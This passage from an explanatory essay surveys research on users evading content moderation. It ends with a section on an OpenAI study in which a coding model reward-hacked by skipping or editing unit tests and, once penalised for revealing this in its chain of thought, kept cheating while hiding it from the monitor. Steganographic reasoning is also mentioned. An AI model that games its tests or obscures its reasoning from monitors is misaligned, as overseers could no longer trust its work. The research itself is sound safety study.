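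Users also play with spelling for fun, so some variants might have appeared without a ban. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017), Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues checked this by comparing the same Instagram data with 4,043 tweets, because Twitter had not restricted the tags. About 52% of the Instagram posts had at least one variant, compared with 15% of the tweets. After the ban, the share rose by 13 percentage points on Instagram and did not change significantly on Twitter. The two platforms had somewhat different users, but the timing suggests that the ban caused much of the respelling.

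The claim in Georgia Tech's headline, that the ban made things worse, is less clear. Posts with variant tags got 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the originals. But the ban had hidden the original tags from search, which would reduce likes on those posts even if interest hadn't changed. Popular users may also have been more likely to adopt the variants. When Stewart and colleagues compared posts by the same person, they found that using a variant made no detectable difference to likes or comments, although posts with more heavily altered spellings got slightly more likes.

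Posts with variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. The ban may have pushed people towards more extreme material. Or it may have put off casual users, leaving posts by the most committed, which would look more severe on average even if nobody had got worse. People who posted for at least ten weeks were slightly more likely to use variants, which gives the second explanation a little support. Choosing between the two would require knowing how many people would have posted without the ban.

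Newcomers used the most altered spellings and tended to return to ordinary ones the longer they stayed. That would be odd if people were gradually learning to evade the ban. Stewart and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have wanted to show they belonged or claim a tag of their own. Some may also have been returning members whose old accounts Instagram had closed, which gave them good reason to be careful with their new ones.

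Moderation has reduced rule-breaking in some other settings, but here many users seem to have replaced the banned words and kept posting the same kind of material.

### Creators who guess at TikTok's rules

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023) interviewed 19 TikTok creators, who each had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers, for *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*. They found the creators by searching for known examples of algospeak, so the interviews can show why people use it but not how many do.

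TikTok had notified most of the creators that they had broken a rule, such as the ones on harassment, dangerous acts or nudity. It had removed videos, temporarily stopped some creators from uploading and banned a few accounts. Klug and colleagues describe all the videos concerned as harmless. One creator, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had flagged a video as harassment because it contained the word "harassment". Another replaced "murder" with an emoji when discussing fiction books, and a sex educator used a peach emoji.

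The notices name the rule but not the word that triggered them, so creators have to guess. They learned by trial and error, by reading the published guidelines, by watching which words other creators avoided, and by checking their own view counts. Five of the 19 thought TikTok had shadowbanned them, meaning it had hidden their videos without telling them. Three others suspected that creators blame shadowbanning whenever a video does worse than they expected, and one of the three called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

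A low view count is weak evidence of a hidden rule because view counts vary widely from video to video. Suppose a creator's video about depression does badly, so the creator writes "depressi0n" in the next one, which gets the usual number of views. The new spelling may have helped, but an unusually bad result is likely to be followed by a better one anyway. If the creator keeps using the new spelling, they won't find out whether the ordinary word was safe.

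Some creators thought TikTok was learning their substitutions. One had switched from altered words to emojis because "TikTok can still figure out what I'm trying to say". Another expected the software would never catch someone who widened their eyes and nodded at the camera.

### Captions that change while the narration doesn't

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured algospeak in 200,913 Chinese videos from 96 YouTube channels. In the videos, a narrator retells the plot of a film and on-screen captions repeat the words, so a researcher can compare an altered caption with the spoken original. At least 73 of the channels also posted on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had far more followers, so their creators probably wrote with Douyin's rules in mind.

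Software read the captions from the video frames. Zhao then looked for one kind of alteration, in which a creator replaces Chinese characters with Latin letters that hint at their pronunciation. For example, a creator might write the word for "elf", pronounced *jingling*, as its first character followed by "L". GPT-4o picked out possible cases and suggested the original words. Zhao checked each suggestion by hand, kept 2,067 altered terms, and counted how often each appeared in its altered and ordinary forms. This method misses emojis, skipped words and any altered terms that GPT-4o overlooked, so the true amount of algospeak is higher.

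About 80% of the channels altered at least one word, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Even for the words on Zhao's list, creators used the ordinary form about 97% of the time.

| Subject of the word | Uses altered | Uses left alone | Share altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 356,856 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 105,741 | 4.2% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 167,343 | 3.5% |
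| Death | 18,097 | 542,289 | 3.2% |
| Superlatives and words such as "first" | 10,082 | 554,101 | 1.8% |

This is an unusually pure case of surface adaptation. A letter replaces a character in the caption, but the narrator still says "kill" aloud and the film's plot is as violent as before.

To find out why creators chose these words, Zhao used Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators run on their scripts to find phrases that might cause trouble. Zhao ran the tools on a random 5% of the captions, but restored the original words first. The study therefore can't show whether the tools would have rated the altered captions as less sensitive, let alone whether the alterations would have got past Douyin's moderation.

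The tools and the creators often disagreed. At least one tool flagged the original form of 61 of the 171 altered words in the sample (36%). Cizhua also raised 947 flags and Check51 raised 3,116 on words that creators had left unchanged. Zhao warns that companies selling such tools may exaggerate the danger, because that makes the tools look useful and a missed word would embarrass the companies.

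Some of the caution has a legal basis. China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best", and platforms enforce it because regulators have penalised many online merchants. But creators also altered "first" when telling the story of a film, although according to Cizhua's own explanation the word is fine when it only indicates sequence, as in "first day".

### Real monitors and imagined ones

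Douyin has publicly listed the language sellers should avoid. Its vice president, Liang Li, said informally that these restrictions do not apply to ordinary users, and called it a rumour that people must write "mi" (rice) instead of "money". Zhao reports that Douyin also claims to recognise sensitive words when users alter them. If both statements are true, algospeak achieves very little there, because users are disguising words that are either already allowed or still recognised by the platform.

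Creators have reason to distrust TikTok, because they have seen others penalised and their own view counts rise and fall without explanation. Zhao blames this distrust for much of the algospeak, and argues that users' beliefs about moderation matter more than what the platform actually moderates. Outsiders can't easily check whether the creators or TikTok are right. Calhoun told Yates that there are no public statistics on TikTok's moderation.

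The advertising law applies most directly to videos with paid advertisements, so these videos hint at how creators respond when a rule certainly exists. Zhao compared them with other videos that the same channels posted on the same day.

| Subject of the word | Share altered, videos with an advertisement | Share altered, other videos that day |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and words such as "first" | 3.0% | 2.2% |
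| Blood | 3.4% | 2.9% |
| Killing | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 2.6% | 5.4% |
| Police | 1.3% | 3.3% |

Creators altered superlatives more often when they had an advertiser, as expected if they were responding to the law. But with an advertiser, they altered words about killing, drugs and police less often, which Zhao could not explain. Creators who believed that Douyin punishes those words should have been at least as careful with money at stake. Only 498 videos had advertisements, and channels with advertisers may differ from the rest.

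If a word becomes rarer even though the platform never flagged it, users may have given up an ordinary word unnecessarily. Similarly, Miller at Comcast may have adjusted her pitch for a measurement that the company had switched off.

Fear of a monitor can also stop people from discussing a subject at all, which a count of altered words can't detect. Zhao found hardly any altered political names or altered words about gay and transgender people, and suspects that creators avoid these subjects. That would be a change in what people say, whether or not the platform would have punished them. But a channel about films has few reasons to name China's leaders, so the absence of their names is not strong evidence of avoidance.

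An altered word also doesn't always show that the user fears a monitor. "Unalive" has spread from TikTok to Twitter, and Calhoun expects more such words to enter offline speech. Some people who say it may have picked it up from friends without thinking about moderation.

### When the monitor is wrong

It may seem unfair to call these word substitutions evasion. If TikTok removes a sex educator's videos even though they break no rule, the removal is a mistake, and the educator corrects it by writing "seggs" instead of "sex".

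Suppose a platform blocks every video that contains the word "suicide". Of 1,000 such videos, 980 are about prevention, grief or news, and 20 encourage people to kill themselves. The filter blocks all 1,000, so 98% of its decisions are wrong. If every creator switches to "unalive", the filter stops blocking the 980 harmless videos but also misses all 20 harmful ones. If the platform then adds "unalive" to its list, the filter will block all 1,000 again.

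The 980 creators had no bad conduct to change, and nothing has improved except that the software doesn't flag them. One creator told Klug and colleagues that the time spent "trying to dodge this little community guidelines bot" could have gone into making genuine and helpful videos. Viewers who search for the ordinary word may also miss a video that would have helped them. The burden seems to fall unevenly, as Calhoun found that the people who most feared suppression were mainly from marginalised groups. Many of the examples in her research came from Black, transgender or queer creators. When talking about race, some replaced the word "white" in "white people" with a tooth emoji.

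The strength of this defence depends on how much of the altered speech is harmless. The creators in the interviews were judging their own videos, and Klug and colleagues excluded videos with graphic nudity, violence or extremism when looking for people to interview. In a better test, independent reviewers would apply the platform's published rules to a random sample of altered posts with the original words restored. If most of the posts broke no rule, improving the monitor would matter more than changing how users behave.

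The defence is weaker for Instagram's hashtags, because the posts using them promoted eating disorders. Even so, the Georgia Tech researchers thought a ban was the wrong response. They proposed leaving the tags searchable and showing links to organisations that could help, or suggesting terms related to recovery.

### How well language models read substitutions

A filter that matches words can't distinguish a warning about suicide from encouragement of it, and it misses a word when someone changes the spelling. Language models can use the rest of the post to interpret an unfamiliar word. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 posts from Bluesky, a platform similar to Twitter. Two people had marked every coded expression in the posts, and 45% contained at least one.

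Each model received four examples, then had to determine whether a post contained coded language and copy out any coded phrases. A second version of the task added a guide to 11 ways of coding a word, such as respelling it or replacing it with an emoji.

| Model | Posts judged correctly, without guide | With guide | Coded phrases found, without guide | With guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 84.3% | 48% | 62% |
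| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 83.2% | 62% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 82.8% | 53% | 59% |

Older methods that learn from labelled examples judged about 68% of the posts correctly. The language models were clearly better, but they still missed at least a third of the coded phrases. The guide also made GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flag more phrases. On 800 Chinese restaurant and shop reviews, the three models judged only 55% to 72% of reviews correctly without the guide, and 63% to 81% with it. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), which tested other models on Chinese reviews, found that none was best on every measure. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but also raised more false alarms.

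These scores would look worse on an ordinary feed. Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately included many posts with likely coded terms, so coded language was much more common in their sample than it normally is. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 posts contain coded language, and a model correctly judges 84% of the posts that contain it and 84% of those that don't. The model would catch 42 of the 50 but also flag 152 of the other 950, so almost four in five of its flags would be wrong.

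Even a correct flag shows only that someone has disguised a word. Firoozfar and colleagues say that detecting coded language can't justify automatic penalties, because people use the same methods to hide abuse and to protect themselves. A platform that penalised coded language would punish some people who promote eating disorders, but also the sex educator who wrote "seggs" because an earlier filter had removed her videos.

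## Online comments after removals, bans and warnings

People who lose a comment or a whole forum to moderation may disguise their wording, but they may also post less abuse, and several large studies have found that some do. But many studies measure abuse by counting the later comments that the platform removed, or by running later comments through the software that issued the penalties. Neither method can distinguish a user who has learned to disguise a threat from one who has stopped making threats.

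### Two forums that Reddit closed

In summer 2015 Reddit, a site made up of forums that its users create and run, banned r/fatpeoplehate, whose members ridiculed overweight people, and r/CoonTown, whose members posted racist abuse of Black Americans. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed every account with at least five posts in either forum. They matched each one to an account of similar age, popularity and activity that hadn't used the banned forum but had posted in others its members liked.

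To measure hate speech, the researchers used software to pick out the 100 words most distinctive of each banned forum. Raters then read examples of each word in use and kept only those that people used mainly to express hatred, which left 18 words for the first forum and 23 for the second.

| | r/fatpeoplehate | r/CoonTown |
|---|---|---|
| Members followed | 22,211 | 3,347 |
| Members who stopped posting on Reddit | 21% | 19% |
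| Matched users who stopped posting | 10% | 16% |
| Fall in members' extra use of the hateful words | 91% | 81% |
| Fall in their extra use of all 100 words | 82% | 59% |

"Extra use" is how much more often members used the words than matched users did, so a Reddit-wide decline can't explain the falls.

Reddit did not use these lists to police its users, so nobody had a reason to avoid the listed words in particular. But the words came from the forums that Reddit closed, so their use would probably have fallen whether or not people's attitudes changed. Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2021) point out in *When the Echo Chamber Shatters* that any group has its own vocabulary, and that hockey fans, for example, are more likely to write "slapshot". If Reddit closed a hockey forum, its members would write "slapshot" less often without liking hockey any less. The raters removed most harmless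 words of this kind, but a former member who switched to an unlisted slur would still seem to have improved. Chandrasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that their lists miss some hateful terms.

A second reason to expect a large fall is that the figures from before the ban include posts in the banned forums, where members had done most of their hateful posting. Closing those forums would have removed most of the listed words even if every member had carried on as before elsewhere.

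Members' behavior in the rest of Reddit is a better test. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,201 subreddits where former r/fatpeoplehate members had already posted and at least doubled their activity after the ban, and 275 for r/CoonTown. Use of the listed words in those subreddits did not change significantly among either the former members or other users. So the former members don't seem to have brought the abuse to those subreddits, but there is no sign that they became more polite there either.

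The users' behaviour seems to have depended on where they were posting. The moderators of the other forums may have refused to tolerate abuse, and Reddit quickly banned replacements such as r/fatpeoplehate2. Like drivers who slow down for a speed camera, the users could really have behaved better on Reddit without having changed as people.

### Members who moved to other sites

Some of the abuse moved elsewhere. Chandrasekharan and colleagues found 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate on Voat, a rival site where former members had set up a new version of the forum. That count, about 7% of the accounts they followed, leaves out anyone who chose a new name. They concluded that Reddit had made these users "someone else's problem" and probably hadn't made the internet as a whole less hateful.

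Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, measured what happened after two Reddit forums made such a move. r/The_Donald was for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels was for men who call themselves involuntary celibates. Reddit banned r/Incels in 2017 and in February 2020 stopped most members of r/The_Donald from posting. Leaders of each group set up their own website and encouraged members to move there.

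Daily posts fell by about 55% among the Trump supporters and 73% among the incels from the 120 days before each move to the 120 days after, and fewer newcomers joined. Because some people kept their usernames, the researchers could follow 8,651 Trump supporters and 286 incels from one site to the other. These Trump supporters typically posted about 40% less than before, and the incels about 30% less. Some of the missing activity may have moved to places the study didn't cover, such as r/Braincels, another subreddit that reportedly became popular after the ban.

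The researchers scored posts with Perspective, a Google program that estimates how likely a comment is to make people leave a discussion. Among Trump supporters who had written at least one toxic post on each site, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32%. For the incels, the increase was about 10%, which is too small to distinguish from chance in such a small group.

This is close to a removal test, because the same people were writing for much the same audience without Reddit's moderators. The result for the Trump supporters suggests that moderation had been restraining them, as Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues interpret it. But losing their forum may also have made them angrier. The police killing of George Floyd also happened during the later period, but the results held when the researchers left out the days after it.

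The toxic share of posts mentioning the Trump supporters' favourite targets, such as "leftists", rose by 42% immediately after the move, but there were 55% fewer posts overall. If members had mentioned those targets in the same share of posts as before, the number of toxic posts mentioning them would have fallen by about 36% (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64). They mentioned them less, so the fall was probably larger. The ban therefore seems to have reduced the total amount of abuse while leaving a smaller and harsher group. Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues say that nobody knows whether this change reduces harm in the real world.

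### Facebook comments near the deletion threshold

Reddit did not ban forums at random, so matched users can only approximate what would have happened without the bans. Automated moderation allows a cleaner comparison. Facebook's software gives each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against threats and incitement to violence. Above one threshold, Facebook hides the comment from anyone who hasn't chosen to see all comments. Above a higher threshold, it deletes the comment and warns the author.

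Suppose the higher threshold is 0.90. A comment that scores 0.901 is barely worse than one that scores 0.899, and the commenters should be alike on average, but Facebook deletes only the first comment. If the two groups of commenters then behave differently, the deletion is probably the cause.

In practice the threshold isn't absolute. Facebook may delete a lower-scoring comment because a user reported it, and another system may spare a higher-scoring one. The comparison therefore needs a correction:

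effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold ÷ jump in the chance of deletion at the threshold

If the chance of deletion rises from 20% to 70% at the threshold, and authors just above it commit 0.06 fewer violations in the following week, the estimated effect of a deletion is 0.06 divided by the 0.5 rise in probability, or 0.12 fewer violations. Statisticians call this method fuzzy regression discontinuity.

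*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to 412 million comments that American adults posted in the summer of 2022. The table shows the estimated effect of a deletion on people who had not recently broken the rules.

| Time since deletion | Change in comments and posts written | Change in number that Facebook hid or deleted |
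|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −4.6 | −0.12 |
| 14 days | −5.7 | −0.14 |
| 21 days | −4.0 | −0.20 |
| 28 days | −2.0 | −0.19 |

Users just below the threshold wrote about 13 comments in the first week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 of them. Against that baseline, a deletion cut later violations by about half. But users who had a comment deleted also wrote a third less, which left Facebook less to penalise. The share of comments that Facebook penalised fell by about a quarter, from roughly 1.8% to 1.3%. After 28 days violations were still down, while the estimated drop in commenting had shrunk. That estimate has a wide margin of error, from 10 fewer comments to 6 more, so it is weak evidence that people were posting as much as before.

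Comments just below the deletion threshold were usually hidden, so the study compares deletion with hiding. At the lower threshold, where it compares hiding a comment with leaving it alone, hiding had no detectable effect on its author's later behaviour.

The weak point of Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West's study is its outcome measure. They counted later comments that Facebook hid or deleted, and the classifier that triggered the first deletion also helped decide which later comments were removed or hidden. Fewer penalties could mean that users made fewer threats or that the classifier missed a larger share of them, because a warned user knows which comment led to the warning and can word the next one differently.

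Other users in the same thread provide a check on this, because Facebook gave them no sign that it had deleted anything and so no new reason to disguise their words. Yet in threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment caused other users to post about 0.9 fewer comments that Facebook went on to hide or delete. Similar threads just below the threshold averaged 1.5 such comments from everyone, including the original author. Disguised wording seems unlikely to explain this drop. The other users also wrote about seven fewer comments overall, so they probably had less to be angry about or the argument ended sooner. In longer threads, deletion had no detectable effect.

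For the warned users themselves, Facebook would need a blind audit of later comments from both sides of the threshold.

### Rule-breakers who might have calmed down anyway

Human moderators are harder to fool with altered spellings than software is. On the subreddit ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Volunteer moderators remove comments that are hostile or break other rules, such as comments that contain only a joke, and they usually tell the author why.

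*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) first compared users' behaviour before and after a comment was removed. Across 2,752 cases, users afterwards broke fewer rules, swore less, persuaded more people and got better votes. But their rule-breaking had been rising until the removal, so they may have posted the offending comment when they were angriest and would have calmed down even without the removal.

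The researchers separated the two explanations by using the moderators' delays, which exceeded two hours in about 40% of cases. For example, suppose two users each break a rule at noon, and a moderator removes the first user's comment at 2:00 and the second's at 2:30. The researchers compare how each user's comments changed around 2:00, when both have had the same time to calm down but only the first has lost a comment.

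With this comparison, removal still reduced the share of users' next comments that moderators removed, both in the same discussion (1,139 pairs of users) and in other discussions (775 pairs). The researchers could not show that removal had caused any of the other improvements.

The moderators who issued the penalty also judged the later comments, and their attention may have varied. A moderator might remove several comments from an argument and then leave. A rude comment posted afterwards would be more likely to stay up, which would look like better behaviour. Comparison with the second user in each pair doesn't correct for this, because both of that user's comments were already there when the moderator arrived. The problem should affect comments in other discussions less, so that result is more convincing.

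Measures of swearing, persuasion and votes provided a second check on users' behavior, and none confirmed an improvement. This doesn't show that users fooled the moderators, because Srinivasan and colleagues could compare only one comment before each removal with one after it, too few to detect a small change in swearing. A user can also start following the rule against empty jokes without swearing any less. The removals seem to have made people follow the rules more closely for at least one comment, but there is no good evidence that the removals made people better at debating.

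The study also excludes users who left the forum. Users left more often after a removed comment than after other comments, and nobody knows whether those who left would have kept breaking rules.

### What Twitter users changed when asked to reconsider

For six weeks in early 2021, Twitter's software checked English-language replies just before users sent them. If a reply seemed offensive, Twitter prompted the user to review it. The user could edit it, delete it or send it unchanged, with no penalty. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) randomly assigned 219,052 users who had written such a reply either to get these prompts or not. All three worked for Twitter at the time.

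Prompted users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. They did not send fewer replies overall. But the classifier that decided when to show a prompt also counted the offensive replies, so part of the difference could come from users disguising their insults.

Users sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Unusually, the researchers also compared 100 of the revised replies with the original drafts to see what users had changed.

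| What the user did | Share of revised replies |
|---|---|
| Removed swearing or an attack | 37% |
| Left the offensive part essentially unchanged | 23% |
| Disguised a word, for example with asterisks | 18% |
| Abbreviated a swear word | 9% |
| Replaced one attack with another | 9% |
| Added an attack | 3% |

Users disguised or abbreviated the offensive words in about three replies for every four they made milder, even though they could have sent the originals. Some may have thought that asterisks made a swear word more polite, but the researchers counted these replies as equally offensive.

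On these figures, disguise would account for less than a third of the drop, even if every disguised reply had fooled the classifier. Users in the prompted group saw an average of about 1.9 prompts each. If they revised 22% of those replies, and disguised or abbreviated words in 27% of the revisions, that comes to about 0.12 replies per user (1.9 × 0.22 × 0.27, before rounding). The total drop was 0.40 per user. Cancelled replies come to about 0.17 per user.

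That calculation misses people who learned to disguise a word before pressing send. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer prompted users wrote a second reply that the classifier flagged, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. Katsaros and colleagues take this as a sign that the prompts influenced later behaviour, but the classifier's results don't show whether users became more polite or just more careful to avoid being flagged.

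They also used human raters, which makes this the clearest second-monitor test among these studies. Before the experiment, raters had judged 1,929 replies that would have triggered a prompt, and only 5% were rated not toxic by a majority. Of 1,113 replies that users had edited after a prompt, 34% were rated not toxic by a majority. The raters saw only the final text, and users weren't adapting to their judgement. If the edited replies had started out as toxic as the earlier sample, editing made about three in ten of them non-toxic. But users may have chosen to edit their milder replies, in which case the true effect was smaller.

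The prompts also seem to have affected people who never saw one. Among replies from users outside the experiment, 2.9% of those sent to prompted users' tweets were offensive, compared with 3.1% of those sent to the control group's tweets. The same classifier measured this difference, but these users, like the other commenters on Facebook, had no prompt to avoid and so no reason to change their spelling.

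### Voice chat in games

Games companies now moderate voice chat too. Modulate sells ToxMod, software that scores players' voice chat for abuse. According to Modulate's *How Rainbow Six® Siege Took Back Its Voice Chat with ToxMod*, the games company Ubisoft began in September 2025 to use ToxMod to warn and mute players. Within two weeks, the toxicity rate per session fell from roughly 37% to 8%.

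ToxMod produced both figures, and two details suggest they overstate how much players' behavior changed. On the first day, flagged incidents were 2.5 times as common as in the previous week, so a starting figure taken around the launch would be unusually high. Modulate also had to stop the software from flagging phrases such as "let's kill him", which is an ordinary instruction in a shooting game. Ubisoft said this kind of tuning continued after the launch, and each correction would reduce the number of flags even if players spoke the same way as before.

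The case study includes one measure that doesn't come from ToxMod. For five years, complaints about toxic voice chat had made up 2% to 4% of what players discussed on social media, or 3% to 8% according to another passage. They then disappeared within about three months. Players may have stopped complaining because the abuse stopped. But some of the earlier complaints may have been about Ubisoft's failure to act, and those would have ended once it acted.

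Modulate's *Voice Moderation in Grand Theft Auto Online* reports a similar decline. It counts a violation when Modulate's software, ToxMod, gives an incident a score of at least 15. By that measure, 3.2% of players broke the rules in a given week during an October 2023 pilot, compared with 0.49% in late 2025. Modulate says weekly human checks found that more than 98% of ToxMod's detections were correct, but the share of violations the software missed is unknown without an audit of the clips it didn't flag.

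The company that runs the game could also use its records to test whether moderation really reduced abuse. Modulate found that players who sounded angry were up to 50% more likely to log off within 15 minutes, and that players sounded angrier after hearing abuse. If moderation reduced abuse, fewer players should log off soon after sharing a session with someone who used to break the rules. The company can count these departures without using ToxMod's scores.

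The rate of disruptive behaviour can also fall because disruptive players play less. *Online Moderation in Competitive Action Games* (2024), a study of Call of Duty: Modern Warfare II, found that moderation reduced disruptive behaviour and also discouraged disruptive players from taking part. Both effects benefit other players, but lower participation doesn't mean that anyone changed their conduct.

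Roblox, a games platform popular with children, has used reports from players as a separate measure. Its software can block a written insult before anyone sees it, but not a spoken one, so it shows speakers a warning on screen (Roblox, 2025). After the first version launched with these warnings, US abuse reports per hour of speech fell by more than 50%, according to Roblox (2026).

Player reports are useful because a listener can recognise an insult that the software misses. This matters especially here because the system's developers told PC Gamer, in *Humans still surpass machines*, that about 50 keywords cover the "vast majority" of offences. But players may report less when they see that software is already dealing with abuse, so without a comparison group the company can't tell whether a drop in reports reflects better behaviour. In June 2026 it released a version covering 22 more languages.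 If it had added them in a random order, it could have compared reports in languages with and without the software.

Northeastern University's *Longer suspensions on platforms like Roblox could help curb bad behavior* describes two experiments that compared longer suspensions with shorter ones and included reports from other players. Users who got longer suspensions reoffended less and received fewer further penalties, and other players reported them less often. Those players usually wouldn't know how long a suspension had lasted, so they probably hadn't just become less willing to report. Playing time fell by at most 2%, so absence from the game explains little of the difference. The effect was much stronger for first-time offenders than for people with several violations.

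## An OpenAI coding model penalised for reasoning about cheating

Most studies of warned social media users had to count later abuse with the same software that issued the warnings. Researchers at OpenAI avoided this problem in an experiment on a coding model. They penalised the model when a monitor detected plans to cheat in its chain of thought, then checked its code for cheating without looking at the chain of thought. The model cheated less than one trained without the penalty, but it still cheated often, and the monitor caught almost none of this cheating.

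Baker, Huizinga and colleagues published the results in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The paper also covers an earlier study without penalties, which shows how useful the model's reasoning was for detecting cheating.

### Catching cheats by reading the reasoning

In the earlier study, OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. In many of the tasks, the model had to add a feature to a software project so that all the project's unit tests passed. A unit test is a short program that checks one part of the software, such as whether a calendar gives the right weekday for a date. The model received the reward if the tests passed.

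The model found two shortcuts that worked on nearly every task. One used a bug to end the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the program skip tests. With either one, the model earned full reward without implementing the feature, so training quickly made both common, until OpenAI's staff noticed and fixed the bugs.

Baker and colleagues used an older model, GPT-4o, to monitor for this kind of cheating. They gave one version of the monitor only the coding model's actions, such as edits and commands, and its final output. They gave the other version the chain of thought as well. Both shortcuts leave recognisable text in the code, so they could find the cases afterwards with a text search and calculate what share of them each monitor had caught.

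| What the monitor saw | Recall, ending early | Recall, skipping tests | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and output | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, output and chain of thought | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor that read the reasoning caught more cheats, and its flags were almost as reliable as the other monitor's. The text search confirmed 77% of them, compared with 81% for the other monitor, and some of the unconfirmed flags were probably cheats of other kinds. Reading the reasoning helped because the model often stated its plan there, sometimes with the words "Let's hack".

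The 95% applies only to two very common shortcuts that people had already identified. The monitor also flagged rarer ones, such as finding a reference solution left in a task by mistake, but nobody knows how many it missed. The result also depends on which model is monitoring. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model given the same full view, caught only 12% of the cases involving the two common shortcuts.

### What the penalty changed

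If a monitor can catch this much cheating, an obvious next step is to use it in training, so that the model loses reward whenever the monitor flags it. Baker and colleagues tried this on a less advanced reasoning model. In each task, the model received a small software project with some failing unit tests and earned reward for making them all pass. The researchers instructed it not to change the tests, but deliberately left it able to.

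The monitor was again GPT-4o, but this time it read only the chain of thought, not the edits. This let the researchers isolate the penalty's effect on the reasoning text. It also made the monitor much easier to fool than one a company would normally use, because editing a test is obvious to anyone who looks at the edits.

To measure cheating, the researchers undid any changes the model had made to the tests and ran them again. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the altered tests but failed any of the originals. Neither the monitor nor the reward used this check, so it worked like the fundraising company's calls to donors. The check missed other ways to cheat, such as writing the expected answers into the code. But when the researchers inspected the model's work, they found editing the tests was the shortcut it learned most easily.

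OpenAI first trained the model without penalising it for reasoning about cheating. The model cheated more and more as training went on, and by the halfway point the monitor was catching almost 100% of the cheating. The monitor caught more because the model had become more open in its reasoning about what it was going to do, not because anyone had improved the monitor.

They then trained it again, giving the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no flag. Throughout training, this model produced more honest solutions than the first one, and it cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor came to miss nearly all of it. In one example, the model reasoned about possible causes of a fault and which functions to check, then changed a test so that it would always pass. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking, meaning that the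 model still takes the shortcut but its reasoning no longer reveals it.

Flags fell both because the model cheated less and because the monitor flagged a smaller share of the cheating. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) says that the penalty did not stop most of the misbehaviour, so most of the drop in flags must have come from the monitor missing more of it. A developer who saw only the flags would have thought that the penalty had almost eliminated cheating.

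The researchers also tried the monitor as a filter. At successive stages of training, they had each model make up to 32 attempts at a task and kept the first one the monitor accepted. Early in training, the penalised model gave more honest solutions under this filter than the unpenalised model, and no more cheating ones. About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised model's accepted solutions began to include many more cheats, while the unpenalised model's cheating rate stayed as low as before.

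By midway through training, the unpenalised model often failed to produce a single attempt in 32 that was acceptable to the filter, while the penalised model could always produce one. Getting no answer is a nuisance for a company, but the failure is visible, whereas an accepted solution with a disabled test looks like finished work.

### Why unrevealed cheating spreads

Under this penalty, cheating that doesn't appear in the model's reasoning scores as well as an honest solution, so training can favour such cheating even without any intent to deceive.

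A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the penalty could help at first and then fail. Suppose that 60% of a model's attempts are honest, 39% cheat openly and 1% cheat without the reasoning revealing it. The tasks are hard, so honest attempts pass the tests 30% of the time. Cheating always passes them, but the monitor flags 95% of the open cheats and none of the others. The average rewards are then 0.30 for an honest attempt, 0.05 for an open cheat and 1 for an unrevealed one. In each round of training, each kind of attempt grows or shrinks in proportion to its average reward:

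new share = old share × its average reward ÷ the average reward of all attempts

| Round | Honest | Open cheating | Unrevealed cheating | Flags per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 39% | 1% | 370 |
| 1 | 86% | 9% | 5% | 88 |
| 2 | 83% | 2% | 15% | 14 |
| 3 | 62% | 0% | 38% | 2 |
| 4 | 33% | 0% | 67% | 0 |

In the first round, the penalty cuts total cheating from 40% to 14%. Honest work replaces most of the open cheating because it is more common than unrevealed cheating. But unrevealed cheating gets more than three times as much reward per attempt, so it overtakes honest work by the fourth round. Flags fall both while the model is improving and while it is getting worse.

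The result depends heavily on how often honest attempts succeed. If they passed the tests 95% of the time, unrevealed cheating would make up only about 2% of attempts after four rounds, but it would keep growing and match honest work after about 80. Real training differs in that a model also gets better at honest coding as it practises. Baker and colleagues likewise say that the balance between good and bad behaviour after training depends on which is easier to learn and which earns more reward.

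Kleinberg and Raghavan's student faced a similar choice, and studied only if cheating took enough effort relative to how much it raised the scores. Unlike the student, a model doesn't have to think of a way to cheat. Training can make unrevealed cheating common as long as the model occasionally does it by chance.

This also applies to penalties on particular words. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues found that models penalised for using certain strings in their reasoning can substitute different ones while still doing the task the same way (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, 2025).

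### The same pattern in smaller models

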